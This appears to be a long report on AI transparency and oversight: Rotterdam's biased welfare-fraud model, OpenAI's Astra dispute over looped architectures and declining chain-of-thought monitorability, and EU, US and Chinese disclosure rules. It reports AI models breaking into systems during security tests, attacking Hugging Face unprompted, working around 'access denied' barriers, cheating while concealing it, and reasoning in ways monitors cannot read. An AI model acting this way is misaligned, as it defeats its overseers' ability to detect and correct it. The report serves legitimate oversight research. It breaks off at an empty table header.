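The records can also be too large for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained another incident. Staff found that set only while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no further incident as severe. An outside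 auditor relying on such a search would have to trust the developer's choice of transcripts and the developer's model to read them.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam's model for predicting welfare fraud is far simpler than a language model, but outsiders obtained its documents, then the trained model, and then the training data, which is rare for a deployed system. Between 2017 and 2021 the city used the model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. Some investigations included home visits where officials reportedly counted toothbrushes. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports analyzed the model for an investigation it published with WIRED in 2023.

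The equivalent of an architecture description for this model would be that it takes 315 inputs and combines the results of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions. A reader could not tell from this who gets a high score, because the questions and the value at the end of each branch come from training.

The city's first reply went much further and included the training code, a list of the inputs with their relative importance, performance reports and a handbook for data scientists. The reporters learned from these that the inputs covered age, gender, language skills and case workers' comments on people's appearance. Age was by far the most important. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than picking people at random, and an outside expert who examined its performance curve called it "essentially random guessing". The code also contained a script for checking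 whether the model flagged some groups too often, which the city confirmed it had not used.

So the documents alone gave good reasons to doubt the model. But a list of important inputs does not show whether an input raises or lowers a person's score. The reporters needed the model file to find that out, and getting it took months of negotiation. With it, they could calculate a score for anyone they could describe.

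The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. The file with the charts also contained the underlying rows of data, without names or phone numbers. The city later confirmed it had disclosed them by mistake. The reporters could now run the model on realistic combinations of characteristics, which they did in two ways.

The reporters first compared groups' scores in the original data and found that parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. Parents also differ from other people in ways that could have explained this, so the reporters made copies of the data in which everyone had the same number of children and nothing else changed. When everyone had one child, the ratio was only 1.09, so most of the gap came from other things associated with being a parent.

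When the reporters changed only gender, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. People with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as the same people with good Dutch. When they changed several characteristics together, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

The data also revealed a weakness that could not be found in the model file. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, whereas a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. The model had learned from very few examples to give young people higher scores.

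The reporters still lacked the labels showing whom the city had found to have broken the rules, so they could show that the model flagged women more often than men, but not whether it was wrong about women more often. The data was also unrepresentative, since about half of the people in it had broken the rules, compared with 21% of people the city had investigated at random. The city retrained the model every year, so the results apply to the version it used in 2020 and 2021. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had produced similar results, but it declined to share details of the replacement model it was building.

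Most other authorities released much less. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. It contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam handed over its model. The Markup's *it takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) points out that the public waited six years after the model was introduced to learn fully how it worked.

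The Dutch government would not disclose the risk indicators in SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare and tax fraud. AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens* quotes the ministry's argument that disclosure would show lawbreakers which data to concentrate on. This argument has some merit for facts that people can misreport, but not for facts they cannot change, such as their age. Without the indicators, outsiders could not check whether the system used language or any other stand-in for ethnicity.

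More than a hundred Dutch municipalities used a cruder scorecard made up of a spreadsheet and a script. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how reporters rebuilt its calculations from these files. Publishing the code of a simple scorecard can amount to publishing the whole model, because the formula contains the numbers that a trained model would store as weights.

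### Which disclosure answers which question

The table assumes that the weights come with enough of the architecture to run the model, and that the data and records are complete and genuine. Proofs of which data a developer used could help establish the second assumption.

| Question | Architecture | Weights | Training data | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much text can the model take in at once? | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |
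| Can it do a particular dangerous task? | No | Yes, if a test succeeds | Hints only | If staff tested it |
| Does it flag one group more than another? | No | Yes, given realistic inputs | Hints only | If staff tested it |
| Did the training data include too few people from some group? | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Which model wrote the data, and did both models start from the same weights? | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
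| Did a penalty apply to the chain of thought? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Does the model take shortcuts without mentioning them? | No | Yes, if a test catches it | No | Yes, for logged attempts |
| Is it free of hidden objectives? | No | Not conclusively | Not conclusively | Not conclusively |

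## OpenAI's Astra: a public dispute over an architecture

In September 2026 the public had to judge a new commercial model without access to its weights, training data or training records, or a description of its architecture. OpenAI was about to release GPT-6 Astra when a leak suggested that the model's design would make its reasoning harder to read. OpenAI responded with one sentence about the architecture, then published a long document of test results two days after the leak.

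### The leak and OpenAI's reply

On 1 September the technology news site The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. Its source, a person with knowledge of Astra's development, described a technique called recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. The technique had improved the model's performance but meant that less of its thinking would be visible. According to extracts in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the article added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, and that people at OpenAI and other companies were more worried about what would happen if developers took the technique further.

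A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times for each token. Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs the middle 20 three times. Each token then goes through 20 + 3 × 20 + 20 = 100 layers, although the developer stores weights for only 60. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that looping is commercially attractive because a company can get more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model.

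Looping can reduce visible reasoning because a result that the model would otherwise have to write down can go round the loop instead. Take an idealised problem that needs *N* steps, each depending on the one before, and a model that can do *D* steps before it has to output a token. Then:

Fewest intermediate results the model must write down = *N*/*D*, rounded up, minus 1

A model that can do 100 steps at a time has to write down at least nine intermediate results to solve a 1,000-step problem. Doubling the model's depth cuts this to four, and a model ten times as deep doesn't need to write down any. Real problems don't divide so neatly, and a model may write down more than it has to. But the example shows why the amount of looping matters more than whether a model loops at all.

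The first reactions came before anyone outside OpenAI knew that amount. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, it might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) quotes two other critics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards nonprofit, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless". He pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened.

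About four hours after the article appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence, and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post.

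Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news very bad if true, but after the reply he called the update "great news" because the increase in hidden depth seemed minor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the same group, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but still saw a race to the bottom, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to help set up an industry-wide standard for monitorability, with careful technical specifications. According to Kahn, several other experts also feared the precedent more than Astra itself.

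Whether OpenAI crossed a red line depends on what the line was. Korbak et al. (2025), which Pachocki co-wrote, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. That is much weaker than a ban on looping, and a company that used the technique sparingly to protect the chain of thought could reasonably say it had followed the advice. OpenAI's record on openness is harder to defend. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the 2025 paper also asked developers to report reductions in visible reasoning. OpenAI did report lower monitorability when it released Astra, but the public learned about the change in architecture from a leak.

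### What the depth claim tells outsiders

If Pachocki's claim is true and OpenAI counted fairly, it rules out the most alarming possibility, which is that Astra reasons at length in activations before writing anything. A model that did this for a thousand steps would be roughly a thousand times as deep as one that made a single pass. A researcher who posts as xuan, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, had said that the news would be worse if Astra did the equivalent of about 100 full passes before each token, which is far more than the factor of two that Pachocki claimed.

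The claim is much less useful for working out what OpenAI built, because the company never officially published GPT-4's architecture and outsiders don't know what number to double. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, to pick an arbitrary number, Astra could send each token through up to 200. The claim would then fit an ordinary transformer with 200 layers, a model with 100 layers that runs twice, or one with 50 layers that runs four times.

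Pachocki also didn't explain how OpenAI counts depth. The two published methods of calculating opaque serial depth, the longest run of computation without readable text, give 4,490 and 1,954 for the same small Gemma model. The first figure is 2.3 times the second, so using one method for GPT-4 and the other for Astra could create or hide a doubling. OpenAI presumably used the same method for both, which would cancel most of the difference. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth correlates strongly with the number of layers in open models, which suggests Pachocki meant that a token goes through at most about twice as many layers in Astra as in GPT-4.

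The figure could also be correct for each token but miss a longer hidden path. MBaert's post on recurrent models described a path that runs from token to token through an overwritten cache, which a per-token count would leave out. Pachocki's sentence doesn't describe Astra's cache, so an outsider can't tell whether Astra has such a path.

The comparison with GPT-4, a model from 2023, also doesn't show how Astra differs from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is what people who had relied on monitoring Sol wanted to know. If Sol had half GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol.

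Astra came out about three and a half years after GPT-4, and that long interval makes the claim more believable. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that ordinary scaling doubles depth every three to four years, so depth would have grown by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2 in that time without any looping. Even if Astra is at the top of Pachocki's range, its depth is about what the older trend would predict.

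No outside party appears to have publicly confirmed the figure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before its release, but its published results cover what the model could do and how it reasoned in text, not how OpenAI built it. In November, Sheffield and colleagues cited the depth claim only as an announcement by OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki has said that OpenAI will share more about Astra's architecture. The public still has only his word for the number, whatever the company tells regulators under EU reporting rules.

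### What the tests of Astra added

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that chain-of-thought monitorability is substantially lower than in earlier models. The main tests come from a set that OpenAI introduced nine months earlier in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In each test, OpenAI gives Astra a task, asks another model (the monitor) a question about how Astra handled it, and compares the monitor's answer with the truth.

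The monitor answers three kinds of questions. In some tests, OpenAI changes the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether the change affected Astra's answer. In others, only a few routes lead to the solution, and the monitor has to identify the steps Astra took. In the rest, the monitor has to judge a property of the result, such as whether Astra cheated on a programming task.

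The score is the share of true cases the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of true cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears no innocent cases. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and varied the information it was given.

| What the monitor could see | Astra's average score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
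|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the drop in the first row came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter than Sol's, were more often empty or nearly empty, and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap largely closed in three test environments when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. It remained in two others, where a change OpenAI had made to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

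Astra's better scores for actions only partly reflect better behavior. In two environments, its final answers acknowledged the added information more often, which OpenAI considers a real improvement. In two others, the difference came mostly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. In a fifth, Astra was as prone to breaking the rules as Sol but worse at concealing it.

AISI's external evaluation, summarised in the system card, tested abilities that make monitoring harder. One test measured how difficult a competition maths problem Astra could solve without writing any reasoning, with difficulty expressed as a length of time. Astra had a 50% success rate at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, an increase of about 8.6 times. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

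A second test measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains or looks like. High controllability is a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something in it. Astra followed such instructions in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%, although both were much worse at this over long stretches of reasoning. AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more phrases that had no clear meaning.

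Ordinary users of Astra see summaries of its reasoning instead of the raw text, and AISI also found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyber tasks. If that continued after release, an outsider who relied on the summaries would have little to monitor, even if the original reasoning was readable.

These results are limited because AISI had little time and did not finish testing Astra as an agent. It also did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. OpenAI says it found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning in ordinary text, which suggests that the greatest risk is in tasks the model can do without writing much.

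Still, the tests gave outsiders information that the depth claim did not. Someone who knew only that Astra was at most twice as deep as GPT-4 would have had no reason to expect an eightfold jump since Sol, or to think that Astra often writes almost nothing. But a model that stops writing and a model that loops can produce the same empty chain of thought, so the tests cannot show how much of the change came from the architecture.

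The drop in monitorability also affects how far other safety results can be trusted. OpenAI released Astra partly because its tests found the model better aligned than Sol. In one test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and counted 34 cases of serious misbehaviour for Astra and 73 for Sol, but it identified these cases by judging the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that this kind of evidence has become less reliable just as OpenAI is relying on it. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the apparent improvement could come from missed cases. The objection applies less to tests that score actions. When Astra met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, it tried to get around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

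### Whether the architecture was to blame

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to something other than architecture. In the system card, it says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not drive the rise in controllability, and fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the chain of thought directly. It found that Astra's controllability, unlike that of previous models, rose during reinforcement learning, and that better performance without written reasoning accompanied the rise. As recently as March, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

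In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) gave three reasons why OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on monitoring. First, models now mix reasoning with using tools and communicating with people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pre-training makes them much more capable before they write anything down. The last two result from greater capability, so a company that avoided looping would still face them.

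*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains all of it. It estimates that Astra's general ability would predict an AISI maths figure of five to nine minutes, but the measured value was three to six times that. The excess might come from contamination, looping, or accidental pressure on the chain of thought during training. The post adds that everyone should hope OpenAI is wrong about the cause, because a company can undo a design choice but can hardly stop its models from becoming more capable.

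OpenAI changed the architecture, the pre-training and the reinforcement learning together between Sol and Astra, so comparing the two models shows only the combined effect. To isolate the effect of looping, someone would have to train two models that differ only in looping, or run one model with different numbers of loops. The experiment with the small Ouro models took the second approach, and more loops made monitoring harder on some tasks but not on most. Only OpenAI could run such comparisons at a scale closer to Astra's.

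On 10 November OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The paper examined how pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect two proxies for monitorability: what a model can do without a chain of thought, and controllability.

For pre-training, the researchers looked at perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the *n* tokens that came next, then:

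Perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pre-training is meant to lower this number.

| Factor | Effect that OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after pre-training | Better performance without a chain of thought |
| Some changes in architecture | Better performance without a chain of thought |
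| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Model-generated data | Can increase controllability |

OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The study supports Pachocki's view in the September dispute that monitorability would decline even without changes in architecture, since better pre-training and more reinforcement learning also reduce it. It also confirms the critics' point that architecture can make the problem worse. The two points are compatible if Astra uses only a little looping, as OpenAI maintains. However, the system card's denial was about controllability, while the November study connects architecture to the other measure, which rose more than eightfold in AISI's test.

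An architecture description covers only one of the study's four factors in monitorability. A reader with a complete description of Astra's architecture would still not know its perplexity, how OpenAI conducted the reinforcement learning, or which models wrote its training data.

Other evidence suggests that the decline is not limited to Astra. On 2 December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening across AISI's tests of unreleased models. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected. A general trend fits OpenAI's explanation better than it fits an explanation based on one company's design. This evidence isn't conclusive, because other companies also keep their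 architectures secret and may have made similar changes.

Three days later draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that models with lower perplexity are reliably better at working without written reasoning, and argued that looping can add to the effect. draganover asks all leading companies to publish the relationship between perplexity and this ability for their own models, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders could then see whether a new model does more unwritten reasoning than expected from its perplexity. A model that does much more would be a good candidate for questions about its architecture.

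### Redwood Research's proposal for depth reports

On 10 September, nine days after the leak, Redwood Research proposed that companies regularly report the approximate opaque serial depth of their models and work with independent evaluators to check the reports. These verified figures would replace statements like Pachocki's.

| | Pachocki's post | Redwood's proposed report |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Within a factor of two | The rough spread of depths, ideally including the deepest model in real use |
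| Compared with | GPT-4, whose architecture is unpublished | Preferably an open model |
| Counting method | Not stated | Published, and applied to open models too |
| Models covered | "Present frontier models" | Every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public one of six months earlier, including internal prototypes |
| Outside check | None | Independent evaluators |

OpenAI could easily have met the second requirement by giving Astra's depth as an approximate multiple of that of its own gpt-oss-120b. That model is public and has a depth of roughly 3,000 by Sheffield and colleagues' rule of thumb, so outsiders could have calculated an absolute number.

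Internal prototypes matter because a company can abandon a design more easily at an early stage, and because the public debate would otherwise lag behind the research. They also matter, Sheffield and colleagues argue, because a shallow model trained on the output of a much deeper one might learn dangerous skills that it could not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its text. They therefore want companies to disclose when they train a model on a deep model's output, which an accurate depth figure for the released model would not reveal.

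The most unusual part of the proposal would let evaluators rely on staff interviews and whistleblowing instead of seeing the architecture. This answers the commercial objection to disclosure, since a company could confirm how deep its models are without revealing their full design.

Interviews seem fairly well suited to establishing how many layers and loops a model has. Many engineers on a project probably know this, so a company that wanted to misreport it would need all of them to go along. Interviews are less suited to details such as the layout of a cache, which staff might honestly overlook or not think of as part of the depth. An evaluator would also need enough technical knowledge to ask about them. For a model with an unusual design, it would be safer to have at least one outside specialist inspect the code.

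Redwood Research accepts that depth is only a proxy and suggests another measure that requires no knowledge of the architecture. A company would track how much each new method raises a model's general capability and how much it raises its capability without a chain of thought. If methods that raised general capability by ten points had usually raised capability without a chain of thought by five, one that raised it by twenty would stand out. This would catch a model that had become much better at unwritten reasoning for reasons unrelated to depth, which is what OpenAI believes happened with Astra.

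Under the proposal, companies would also share their evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months, and give outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets. Each company would publish a policy stating which kinds of architecture it considers risky, what evidence would clear them, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would also disclose roughly how much of its research computing power and staff goes to risky designs, to show how seriously it is pursuing them. Redwood acknowledges that these disclosures would reveal some intellectual property but argues that the public interest justifies them.

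OpenAI's commitments so far are less specific. In the system card, OpenAI promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. It does not name the limit, so nobody outside the company could tell when OpenAI had reached it.

Several people at OpenAI have nevertheless asked for shared rules. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 paper and then an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he would love the leading companies to commit never to train a large recurrent model that people cannot monitor. In his essay, Pachocki calls for widely mandated safety requirements that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI, compared the September argument to fighting on social media over listed companies' finances instead of reading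 audited accounts. He wanted legislation that would let independent experts examine architectural decisions and report their candid views to the government and the public.

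## What laws and company documents disclose

AI companies must already give regulators some of the information that critics wanted about Astra. The EU requires an architecture description for most general-purpose models, but the public can't read it. California and New York focus on published safety policies, and China requires companies to register their algorithms.

### What the EU makes companies write down

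The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks and include the models behind chatbots. A company that offers one in the EU must keep technical documentation, with an exception for some openly released models. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what the documentation has to cover. The architecture and the number of parameters are on the list, along with:

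- the design of the model and its training process, including the main choices and the reasons for them
- what the company designed the model to optimise for
- where the training data came from, how much there was, and how the company selected and filtered it
- the computing power, time and energy that training took

Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones, must also document their evaluation methods and results. Where applicable, they must describe their adversarial testing, their fine-tuning, and how the system's software components fit together.

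This covers much more than an architecture description, but it doesn't include the weights or training logs, and it mostly records what the company meant to do. For example, an honest filing would have left out Google's penalty on written reasoning because the penalty was accidental.

Annex XI also doesn't specify how detailed the architecture description must be, only that the information should be appropriate to the model's size and risk. One company could write "a transformer with mixture-of-experts layers" and another could supply a complete computation graph. A regulator could calculate opaque serial depth only from the computation graph.

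| Document | What it covers | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex XI documentation | Architecture, parameter count, design choices, data and training | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Annex XII documentation | Architecture, parameter count and what is needed to build on the model | Companies that build the model into their own products |
| Summary of training content | The main sources of training data | Everyone |

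*Annex XII*, published by the European Commission, entitles a company that builds a product on someone else's model to know the model's architecture and parameter count, but a hospital that bought the finished product would not have that right.

Companies can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply. Its transparency chapter turns most of these duties into a standard documentation commitment. For models with systemic risk, signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model and its risks. A 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues had only recommended reporting on monitorability, and Constantin points out that the Code makes it part of a filing to the AI Office. The AI Office may therefore know much more about Astra than the public does.

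### Whether the EU can check the documents

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes its powers as a sequence that starts with requests for documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model and demand access to it. Article 93 lets it require a company to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover.

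Article 92 matters most for verification because it lets the Commission examine more than the description. The Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for access through an API, the interface through which software sends queries to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API normally gives only black-box access, and source code shows the architecture but not the learned values. Neither weights nor activations appear in the article, so an auditor who wanted them would have to rely on a broad reading of "technical means".

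In its guidance for companies, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with them its "first tool of choice". It uses its formal powers when those dialogues don't resolve a concern, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

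The EU is using its powers, but asking a company questions is very different from testing its model. The Commission can fine a company for supplying incorrect or misleading information, which gives companies a reason to be accurate. The threat of a fine does less to prevent honest mistakes, or false statements that nobody could check without access to the model.

The AI Office also has to know when there is something to ask about. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of July's attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post (高, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, which reports his complaint, also describes a new confidential channel through which people who work with AI companies can report violations. Such reports could expose a false architecture description, as whistleblowing is meant to do in Redwood Research's proposal.

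The rules on secrecy are not yet final. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), draft procedures from October would let companies see the Commission's case file only through outside advisers. Each of six investigative steps would also restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years. That could matter for faults that take years to discover.

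### Safety frameworks and algorithm filings

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a transparency report when they release a new model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Neither law requires companies to publish their models' architecture.

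Unlike the EU's technical documentation, these frameworks are public, so anyone can cite them when a company appears to have broken a commitment. But a framework shows only what a company has promised, and neither law gives the public a right to the internal records that would show whether staff kept those promises. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

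Incident reports are more useful as a check because they describe actual events, which can contradict a framework's claims. But a company can report only the incidents it notices, and Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models missed one.

China's system relies more directly on descriptions. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launching the service. Article 24 of the rules requires the filing to include the company's name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication.

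Outsiders can learn from the public register which companies run which algorithms and roughly what the algorithms are for. The "type" is a broad category, such as personalised recommendation or content generation, so it reveals less than an ordinary architecture description. The self-assessment might be more informative, but it goes to the regulator. An outsider therefore can't tell from the register whether or how thoroughly the state checked a filing.

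### An inventory of 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu, both of Lexsi Labs, tried to measure how far the requirements in such rules exceed what anyone can verify. Their May 2026 inventory has 21 entries: 17 laws, guidelines and codes from 13 jurisdictions, and four for comparison, including the vetoed SB 1047.

For each entry, they estimated the level of access assumed by the evidence accepted under the rule and the level that independent evaluators could routinely get in 2024 and 2025. They placed both on a five-step scale: behavioural (queries only), outside-the-box, grey-box, white-box and state-embedded, where state bodies check the system using legal powers. An "audit gap" exists when the first level is higher than the second. An entry is green if evaluators already have enough access, amber if special arrangements could close the gap, and red if the necessary access isn't in use anywhere.

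| Main case | Access the accepted evidence assumes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's AI Verify and related framework | Queries | Green and amber |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Queries and documents | Amber |
| California's SB 53 | Queries and documents | Red |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Queries and documents | Amber |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Queries and documents | Amber |
| Council of Europe AI Convention | Queries | Amber |
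| OECD Recommendation on AI | Queries | Amber |

None of the seven is fully green. Singapore comes closest because its toolkit tests narrow properties, such as robustness to specified inputs or differences between groups, which an outsider can retest.

The ratings are hard to reproduce from the definitions. SB 53 has the same access code as Article 55 and the Korean and Indian rules, and Seth and Sankarapu say they applied one rule for what evaluators can get, so all four should have the same colour. But their rating of SB 53 also depended on how they interpreted the law. The law requires the developer to report how it assessed catastrophic risk, and they infer that this report is meaningful only if the developer can show, among other things, that its model has no hidden objectives. They rated the law red because evaluators can't establish that from queries and documents.

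The inference is debatable, since a company can describe how it assessed a risk without claiming to have ruled it out. Much of the overall result also depends on this inference, because a rule fails to match if even one claim that Seth and Sankarapu infer from it is unverifiable, and nobody can yet verify the absence of hidden objectives. So it is unsurprising that their finding held when they changed the ratings of five disputed entries.

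The inventory's coding is, by its own account, partly a judgement about what evaluators ought to be able to get. Only four of the 21 entries were checked against the primary legal text, and the rest rely on secondary sources. The inventory is therefore better read as an argument about what these rules imply than as a measurement of them.

Their distinction between whether a disclosure satisfies the law and whether outsiders can verify it doesn't depend on the ratings. A company can satisfy SB 53 by publishing the required report, even if no outsider can check its conclusions. Likewise, a company that files its parameter count with the AI Office has met that part of its duty, even if no one checks the number against the model.

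### What companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41 out of 100. Five companies described their flagship model's architecture in detail. Six, including OpenAI and Google, received no points for basic information about the model, a category that covers its size, components and architecture.

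Companies revealed even less about their data. Eight of the 13 scored zero for disclosing properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. None adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate the model, so a reader can't tell how much of a good score came from training on the test questions.

| Company | Model information | Data properties | Risks |
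|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| Alibaba | 75% | 20% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Average of all 13 | 38% | 15% | 32% |

Alibaba said a lot about how it built its model and nothing that counted about risk, while OpenAI did nearly the reverse. Anyone who judged their openness about safety by how much they disclosed about architecture would have misjudged both companies.

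The scores apply to one flagship model per company, chosen in May 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Both companies have published detailed architectures for their open models, gpt-oss and Gemma, so their zeros reflect decisions about particular products rather than a general policy of nondisclosure. The index is also more than a year old, and companies replace their flagships every few months.

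The average had been 58 the year before, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because Wan and colleagues rewrote the index, keeping only nine indicators unchanged and making several others stricter. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped disclosing the computing power it used for training. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the centre that helps run the index.

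Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, so the scoring was fairly consistent. After companies saw their first scores and responded, the scores rose by almost ten points on average, so a low score can partly reflect a company's failure to respond. The scores measure whether a statement exists and is specific enough, so a company that published a false parameter count would get the same point as one that published a true count, unless the scorers happened to know it was false.

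A survey of documents can show that information is missing from the public record, and which companies disclose something that others call impossible to disclose. IBM, for example, was the only company to release code that lets outsiders train and run its model. Such a survey can't show that a disclosed claim is true or that an undisclosed test never took place.

### Which disclosures outsiders could check

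*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) looks at a narrower set of documents but considers whether anyone could verify them. It updates an audit from a July workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The July version asked companies to give qualified outsiders access to the raw chain of thought. After OpenAI released Astra, the update also asked for relevant details of the architecture, because a model can write a chain of thought and still do much of its reasoning outside it.

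One paper rates 21 possible disclosures from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including how informative each would be and how well an outsider could verify it. It then chooses five indicators and checks what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind report on them.

| Disclosure | How informative | How verifiable by outsiders | What the three companies report |
|---|---|---|---|
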